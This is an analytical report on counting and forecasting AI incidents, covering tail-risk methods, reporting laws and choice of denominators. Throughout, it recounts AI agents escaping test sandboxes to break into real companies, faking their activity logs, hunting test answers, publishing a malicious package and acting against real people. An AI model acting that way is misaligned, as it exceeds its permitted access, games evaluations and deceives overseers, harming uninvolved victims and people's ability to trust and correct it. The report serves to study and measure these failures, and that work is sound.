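A hypothetical building site has 400 cut hands a year, none of which could be fatal, and 20 tools dropped from scaffolding, each with a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone below. The expected number of deaths is 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1 a year. If gloves prevent half the cuts, minor events fall by 48%, from 420 to 220, but expected deaths stay at 0.1. If tool tethers prevent half the drops instead, minor events fall by only 2%, from 420 to 410, but expected deaths halve to 0.05.

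Minor incidents help predict major ones when both come from the same hazard and the same failed safeguard, and only luck determines which one occurs. A dropped spanner that lands beside a worker meets this condition, but a cut hand on the same scaffold does not. Hopkins makes a similar point in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, where he recommends counting frequent precursors of the hazard in question. Even Manuele accepts that common accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a lot of energy, as with vehicles or electricity.

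Even a count of the right events is a reliable predictor only while p, the chance that one of them becomes a major incident, stays the same. If a scaffold rises from two storeys to ten, workers may drop no more tools than before, but each dropped tool is more dangerous. Similarly, an AI agent's errors become more dangerous when users give it wider permissions, even if it makes no more of them.

### Anthropic's agent incidents

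Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, are a good case for applying this condition to AI. Anthropic attributed them to biased reasoning, where a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness, where it kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical earlier. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore judged the break-ins to be more serious cases of known failings. But it also said its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

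This somewhat supports the idea that minor and serious failures share causes. But system cards describe many minor failures, and after almost any serious incident someone could find one that resembles it. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said beforehand which failures were likely to lead to break-ins. It would also help to know how many similar failures never led to anything worse.

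Anthropic's later tests are more persuasive. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, also did unusually badly on narrower tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is what one would expect if the same tendencies produce both mild and severe failures. But Anthropic designed these tests with the incidents in mind and ran them on only a few models, so the results do not show that Anthropic could have predicted the incidents.

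The known failings also did not cover the circumstances. The test systems were connected to the internet by mistake, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, with no solution within the exercise's scope. In the formula, the company had seen some events of the right kind (n) but had no estimate of the probability that one would lead to a break-in under those conditions (p), so it had reason to worry about recklessness but could not have calculated the risk from its system cards.

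### Extrapolating from near-failures

A developer can avoid relying on a ratio by measuring how close a model comes to one specific failure, then extrapolating to a larger number of uses. For fairly common failures, neither step is needed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), although the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The method is unreliable for very rare failures. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it.

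Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the probability of the bad answer the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it quantifies a near-failure that a tester who asks only once would almost certainly record as a pass.

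Such near-failures are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, and for Llama-3.2-1B from 16.6% to 99.5%. The models that did worst on single answers also did worst on repeated ones, as the shared-cause argument would predict. But the increase ranged from 6-fold to 60-fold, so the ratio was not fixed, even with the same requests and the same definition of harm.

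#### The mathematics

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means that the query is more likely to produce the behaviour. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ:

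ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Converting ψ(n) back into a probability gives the forecast. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same fraction. Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the worst has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries.

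| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

In this invented example, the testers would probably never see a failure if they asked each query once. But among a million queries, they should expect the worst one to cause a failure about once in 15 attempts.

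The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. One, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting that pattern in language models, but no proof, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

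They use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when a model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

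#### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of behaviour frequency had an average error of roughly a factor of six, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of several thousand.

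Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that directly. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst query in the larger set had an elicitation probability above 50% but no query in the evaluation did. For multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, the average error in the worst-query probability was only 0.05, although a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

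A factor of 50 is a large error for a safety forecast. A developer might still be able to use such a forecast to tell that a failure absent from its tests is likely to appear within a week of release, but could not use it to choose between two models with similar forecasts.

#### What the forecasts assume

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the two most important assumptions are that the tail stays straight well beyond the measured points and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. If one query in 100,000 contains a new trick for getting round a model's refusals, an evaluation of 1,000 queries will probably miss it. In that case, the evaluation's ten highest scores can't be used to estimate how well the trick works.

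They tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used only prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk had been too low only 34% of the time. This may be because Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instructions, while real users' requests vary widely in content and wording.

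Schwarzer and Niekum also tried to fix the problem by training models so that their worst scores fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error on held-out toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training may lower a model's measured risk without making it safer, for instance by moving the harmful words later in its reply.

Other researchers make rare failures common enough to count. Angell and colleagues deliberately alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate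 variations on them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three steps, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. So far they have used this method to study overlong and repetitive answers, and the probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, not to those of real users.

Tail extrapolation fits the common-cause condition better than Heinrich's triangle does, because it compares weak and strong tendencies towards the same failure rather than predicting, say, break-ins from rude replies. However, someone has to define the failure and include the right situations in the evaluation. Before its incidents, Anthropic could have measured how often Claude attacked targets in ordinary cybersecurity exercises and extrapolated to millions more. If none of those exercises combined an accidental internet connection with the lack of a legitimate solution, the forecast could have been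 accurate for ordinary exercises and still have missed the break-ins.

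## What counts as one AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the European Union, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Laws and databases define an incident differently, so the same breach can count in one official total but not in another.

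### Definitions in force

The AI Incident Database has one of the broadest definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because an allegation is enough, an entry does not mean anyone has established what the system did.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, which can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The harm may be indirect, and it may come from developing an AI system as well as from using one.

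The laws are narrower and newer. In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act covers any "serious incident", which means one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
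- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days and most other cases within 15 days. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so a provider that fails to notice an incident has no deadline. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

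California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

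An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 also uses that definition.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm also counts | None |
| OECD | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, though a breach of fundamental rights law is enough | 2, 10 or 15 days |
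| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Same as above | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | In three of the four categories | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours |

Requiring harm has practical advantages. A death is easier to verify than a risk, and a high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

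The drawback of requiring harm is that a developer may see a dangerous event without ever seeing its consequences. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer has the transcript, but any injuries happen somewhere else and perhaps months later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system, but if a report requires harm, the warning can come only after the first harm has occurred.

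State laws also exclude many systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the RAISE Act determines which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. An agent built on a smaller model that anyone can download may do just as much damage, but the model's developer has no duty to report the damage and often no way of knowing about it.

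### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safety filters and confined the models to an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

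The AI Incident Database's definition clearly covers a break-in at a real company, and the OECD's probably does too. Only the deception category in California's law could apply, because there were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of that category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The law exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but the exemption arguably did not apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the breach was far from causing mass injury.

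On August 10 a state official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, outside investigators from the research group METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much more plausible. The official may still have been right, because the risk of catastrophe remains hard to prove. But the timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a developer can't tell whether it must report an event until it knows the results of an investigation.

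In Europe the legal position is also unclear, although OpenAI notified the authorities. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the breach was a serious incident, because it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission says the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

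A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. That might exempt the unreleased model, though perhaps not GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and asked for more information. It sent a similar request to Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the broadcaster Euronews. OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A count of formal reports would miss that incident. The public could not easily check such a count in California, because the legislature exempted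 incident reports from the state's public records law.

### The federal definition of a control incident

The US federal government became more involved in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The model should have used a practice form. The department processed none of the applications.

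On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) said that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Within days the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. It has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

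Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a definition in mid-October that is more useful for counting. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. The event counts whether it happens in development, evaluation or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside. The agencies define near misses separately.

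By this definition, the Hugging Face breach is clearly an incident. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications look like one too. But if an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and an agent obeys it by deleting a customer's files, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it would not normally count as a control incident. A chatbot's encouragement of a suicidal user would not count either, unless the system had also acted outside its operator's controls. The definition is suitable for counting how often agents exceed their limits, but it would miss much of the harm that AI systems do.

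The practices are voluntary, and the companies have begun to write their own rules. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic has promised regular publications with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This is better than no reporting, but totals based on each company's own criteria will not be comparable.

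### Events in testing and internal use

The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during tests, and there are good reasons to leave such events out of a count of failures in public use. One is that testers try to make models fail. A developer that tests more aggressively will find more failures, and its record shouldn't look worse than that of a rival that hardly tests because of it.

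Conditions in a test also differ from those in ordinary use. Anthropic's models were working without the safeguards that come with its released products, and they had instructions to attack something. The company thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. On that view, these events reveal more about how companies run tests than about what their models do for customers. (Thallam nevertheless suggests that Congress could set up a reporting scheme.)

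One reason to include them is that the victims were real companies with no part in the tests. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and that it may run them with fewer safeguards. A count limited to public products would leave out the systems most able to do damage. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that mandatory reports cover training, evaluation and internal use.

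Anthropic's own follow-up tests also weaken the claim that the behaviour is confined to hacking exercises. The company gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish without testing or crossing a boundary. Claude Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, although the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never did. People do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, but such tasks may be rare, so 59% is not an estimate of how often this happens to customers.

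On balance, the case for including test events is stronger, provided they are counted separately from events in public use. A model that attacks a simulated company inside a closed test has produced a test result, and counting it as an incident would penalize developers for testing carefully. If the same model reaches a real company, that is an incident wherever it started. Events in internal use also need a separate count. When a developer's staff give an agent real work with real access, the agent is in use, even if the public cannot buy it.

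California already treats internal use partly separately. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries cover risk assessments but don't count events. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker risk assessments if its duty to report depends on them and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

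### Runs, models and victims

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents, but a reader could count the same events differently. Three of the incidents were single test runs. The other covered four separate runs of one test, and in each run Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. In one of the single runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

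| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Outside partners whose tests had the fault | 1 |
| Incidents, as Anthropic groups them | 4 |
| Models involved | 4 |
| Test runs | 7 |
| Systems that installed the malicious package | 15 |

All of these totals are correct. The first row matters to whoever has to repair the tests, because all four incidents occurred in one partner's exercises and involved an internet connection that should not have been there. The number of runs shows that Opus 4.7 made its mistake more than once, which a count of incidents does not show. The last row comes closest to measuring how far the harm spread, but it covers only one incident, and the other three also had victims. It also counts systems rather than victims, and one organisation may own several of the 15.

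The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between companies. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved a single copy of Claude. Anthropic's record is four times worse than OpenAI's when counted by incident, but OpenAI's is 100 times worse when counted by agent. Neither figure is a sound basis for ranking the companies, especially as both have disclosed other incidents since.

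Industry has the same ambiguity and keeps separate counts of events and of people harmed. The explosion at Texas City was one process accident, but it killed 15 people and injured 180. An engineer who wants to know how often the plant fails needs the number of accidents, while a hospital planning for emergencies needs the numbers of deaths and injuries.

AI developers could do the same by fixing a grouping rule beforehand. A reasonable rule would count actions as one incident if they have the same immediate cause and target and happen within a set period. The four Opus 4.7 runs would be one incident if they all took place within that period. The model submitted one of the visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, so they would be two incidents with a one-month limit but one with a six-month limit. The exact limit matters less than using the same one in every report.

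### One flaw and millions of users

Grouping failures into incidents is harder when the flaw is in a released model, because every user has the same model. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot give the wrong dose of a children's painkiller. Over ten days, 5,000 parents receive the wrong answer, 40 follow it and 3 children need hospital treatment. A newspaper reports on one of the children. The developer could count this as 1 flaw, 5,000 wrong answers, 40 overdoses or 3 injuries, and a public database that relies on news would probably have one entry.

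If the developer counts only flaws, a fix after five days scores the same as a fix after ten, even though the earlier fix would prevent roughly half the overdoses. If it counts only wrong answers, a single widespread flaw can dominate the total. A second flaw that produced 20 wrong answers would barely change that total, although it might be just as dangerous to the people who received them. The developer should record each flaw once, along with the number of times it occurred, the number of people who acted on it and the number harmed. The last two numbers will usually be estimates, since most people do not tell a chatbot what happened next.

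Gomez and colleagues show that a reporting system can miss severe harm if it looks only at individual events. They tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. One involved the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images of people an hour. Any one image might rate as fairly minor, and the criteria flagged the case as severe only because they allowed events with a shared cause to be assessed together. The same was true of psychological harm to chatbot users. The EU already requires banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents with the same root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

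A shared cause can also be too broad to define an incident. Anthropic traced the break-ins partly to biased reasoning, and its automated checks found milder forms of such reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. If every case of biased reasoning belonged to one incident, that incident would never end. A cause should be specific enough for someone to fix it and check that the fix worked.

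Some harms have no clear beginning or end, however narrowly anyone defines the cause. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions and give emotional dependence on chatbots as an example. They suggest treating these conditions as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month but investigates when losses rise above a set tolerance. For AI, this would mean tracking the level of harm continuously and recording an incident when it changes abnormally. The weakness is that the starting level becomes normal even if it is far too high, so someone other than the developer should help set the tolerance.

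### Counts depend on looking

Anthropic's total also depended on how it searched. Its first scan missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, and its much wider second scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A search can miss an incident because nobody looks at the right transcript, as happened the first time, or because the reviewer looks at it and does not recognise the incident. The wider scan mostly addressed the first problem. It also found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it can recognise them, but four is a small sample. A scan that detected only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Those four may also have been easier to spot than any that remain, since people had already found them once. Anthropic reports that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Claude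 Mythos 5 incident, the one it considers most worrying.

"No others as severe" also doesn't rule out milder incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed several, including the visa applications and a false homicide tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

Outside investigators can help, but only within the limits they accept. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face breach to 18 days in June and July, according to Mission Local, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Such an investigation can establish what happened in those 18 days, but not how many incidents occurred that year.

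Automated searches also miss incidents that people notice. In a study of cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), people reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company with 1,000 incidents in those proportions would count only 617 if it relied entirely on its monitors. Making complaints easy to submit could then raise the count by 62% without any change in how the AI behaved. The study covered faults in running services, so the share may well be different for harmful behaviour by agents.

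The incident count can rise even as a system becomes safer. If a developer has 100 incidents one year, searches half its records and recognises 40% of the incidents in them, it will publish a count of 20. If the true number falls by 40% to 60 the next year, but the developer searches all its records and recognises 80% of the incidents, it will publish a count of 48, more than double the first.

A count of zero is the hardest to interpret. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean their models had never escaped. Meta has since disclosed incidents. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, and how the public learned of it nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment.

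### What to publish with a count

Anyone who publishes a number of AI incidents should therefore publish the following with it:

- the definition, including whether harm must have occurred and who decided which events met it
- separate totals for public use, internal use and testing
- the rule for grouping events, with the number of runs or occurrences and of people or systems affected
- when each incident happened, when the developer found it and when it told those affected
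- which records the developer searched and how, what it left out, and how many incidents came from people rather than monitors
- any corrections to earlier counts or explanations

The model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A quarterly report would put the incident in the third quarter if it used the date of the tip or of its detection, and in the fourth if it used the date the police heard about it. A developer that switched between these methods could move incidents out of a bad quarter.

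The explanation for an incident can also change. In July Anthropic described its first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, and in September it attributed them to misalignment. They still counted as three incidents, but anyone counting failures of the models themselves would have had to revise the total.

Anthropic's September assessment contains most of what a reader needs. In summary, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents, over seven runs of pre-release tests from one partner, and 15 systems installed a malicious package in one of the incidents. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed it. A second search, of 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe. This summary is longer than a single number, but a reader could compare it with next year's figure and know whether Anthropic had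 counted the same things.

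## Rates and the choice of denominator

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Like any raw count, these figures are the product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

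The researchers estimated from other data that relevant conversations tripled between the two years, while the share that went wrong fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. Harmful conversations therefore became about 1.7 times as common (3 × 0.56). Reporting would have to account for the remaining factor of about 3.6 in the sixfold rise. This illustration is rough because the 12 entries include three safety tests and three general stories, but it suggests that most of the increase had little to do with how chatbots behaved.

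If the count covers instances of harm instead of entries, the total rises from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from two general stories, one about OpenAI's own statistics on suicidal users and one about chatbot characters that promote self-harm.

Dividing a count by exposure adjusts for the amount of use, but not for changes in reporting. A rate based on reported incidents will still rise if people become more willing to report them.

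### How the self-harm estimate works

Nobody had published the number of relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built it up from public figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main AI chatbots at the start of the period and about 60% at the end. Scaling up for the other chatbots gives 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, with straight lines filling in missing months.
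4. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
5. OpenAI's tests of successive models imply that about 60% of replies in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, this gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week (34 million × 0.15%), of which about 31,000 were harmful. Adding up the weekly figures for each year gives 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million (60%) were harmful, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million (33%) were harmful.

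Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the yearly totals do not show that it fell sharply after July 2025. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations rose to about 150,000 a week in July, then fell to about 29,000 a week in December. The December figure was slightly below that of January 2024, even though there were seven times as many relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

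The inputs also have weaknesses. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years, so all of the estimated growth in relevant conversations comes from growth in users. The shares of bad replies come from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging". Models probably do better in ordinary ones, in which case both totals are too high. A reply can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without encouraging any action.

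Some of these errors matter less for the trend. If the true share of bad replies was half the estimate in both years, it still fell by 44%. But an error that changed between the years can distort the trend. ChatGPT's share of traffic was falling, so the 2025 estimate depends more on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, may not have improved when ChatGPT did.

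The researchers gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (growing use with falling harm per use) and 9.8% to "escalating" (rising harm per use while use is not falling). These weights come from a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Both error factors are rough guesses, so the weights are less precise than their decimals suggest. A regulator could reasonably treat improvement as more likely than not, but shouldn't relax its oversight because of this result.

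### The same break-ins as a share of different totals

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show how much a rate can change with its denominator. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six such runs among the 141,006 reviewed. By September, Anthropic had a seventh run and a far larger set of transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

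| Runs with an incident | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Anthropic, July) | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 (Anthropic, September) | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 (Anthropic, September) | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 10 (AISI, all models) | 122 test runs | 1 in 12 |
| 9 (AISI, Claude Mythos 5) | 43 test runs | 1 in 5 |
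| 1 (AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 35 test runs | 1 in 35 |

The two September rates assume that each run produced one transcript. That looks right for the July set, which Anthropic later described as roughly 141,000 transcripts. But the 481 million transcripts also include logs from subagents, copies of the model that handle part of a task, so a single run may have produced several. If so, there were fewer than 481 million runs, and the rate per run is higher than 1 in 69 million.

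Most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in, so the July denominator is better because it covers only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The number of hacking exercises that were actually connected to the internet and had no easy solution inside the exercise would be better still. A developer can always lower its rate by adding harmless transcripts to the denominator, and the result will be arithmetically correct.

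AISI's rate of 1 in 5 is no closer to the risk in ordinary use. The institute deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The rate would be useful for comparing Claude Mythos 5 with another model tested under the same conditions, but multiplying it by the number of Claude's users would give a poor estimate of how many incidents to expect.

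The numerator is also a choice. AISI counted 19 separate actions in the 10 runs, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all of them in one entry.

### Users, conversations, tasks, actions and hours

Agents and chatbots have no unit of exposure as natural as the mile. In the invented example below, a company replaces its agent with a version that can take on longer tasks. The number of users doubles from 100,000 to 200,000, but they give it half as many tasks.

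| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 40 | doubled |
| Per 100,000 users | 20 | 20 | none |
| Per million tasks (1 million, then 500,000) | 20 | 80 | quadrupled |
| Per million actions (10 million, then 50 million) | 2 | 0.8 | down 60% |
| Per 100,000 hours of work (50,000, then 125,000) | 40 | 32 | down 20% |

The company could truthfully report that its agent now had 60% fewer incidents per action, even though each task was four times as likely to end in an incident.

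Users are a good denominator for working out how many people a product affects. But if each person has twice as many conversations, the incident rate per user doubles even though the chatbot is no worse. Dividing by all users can also make a serious failure look negligible. If 0.15% of weekly users discuss suicide and 8% of those get a bad reply, the failure rate among all users is only 0.012%.

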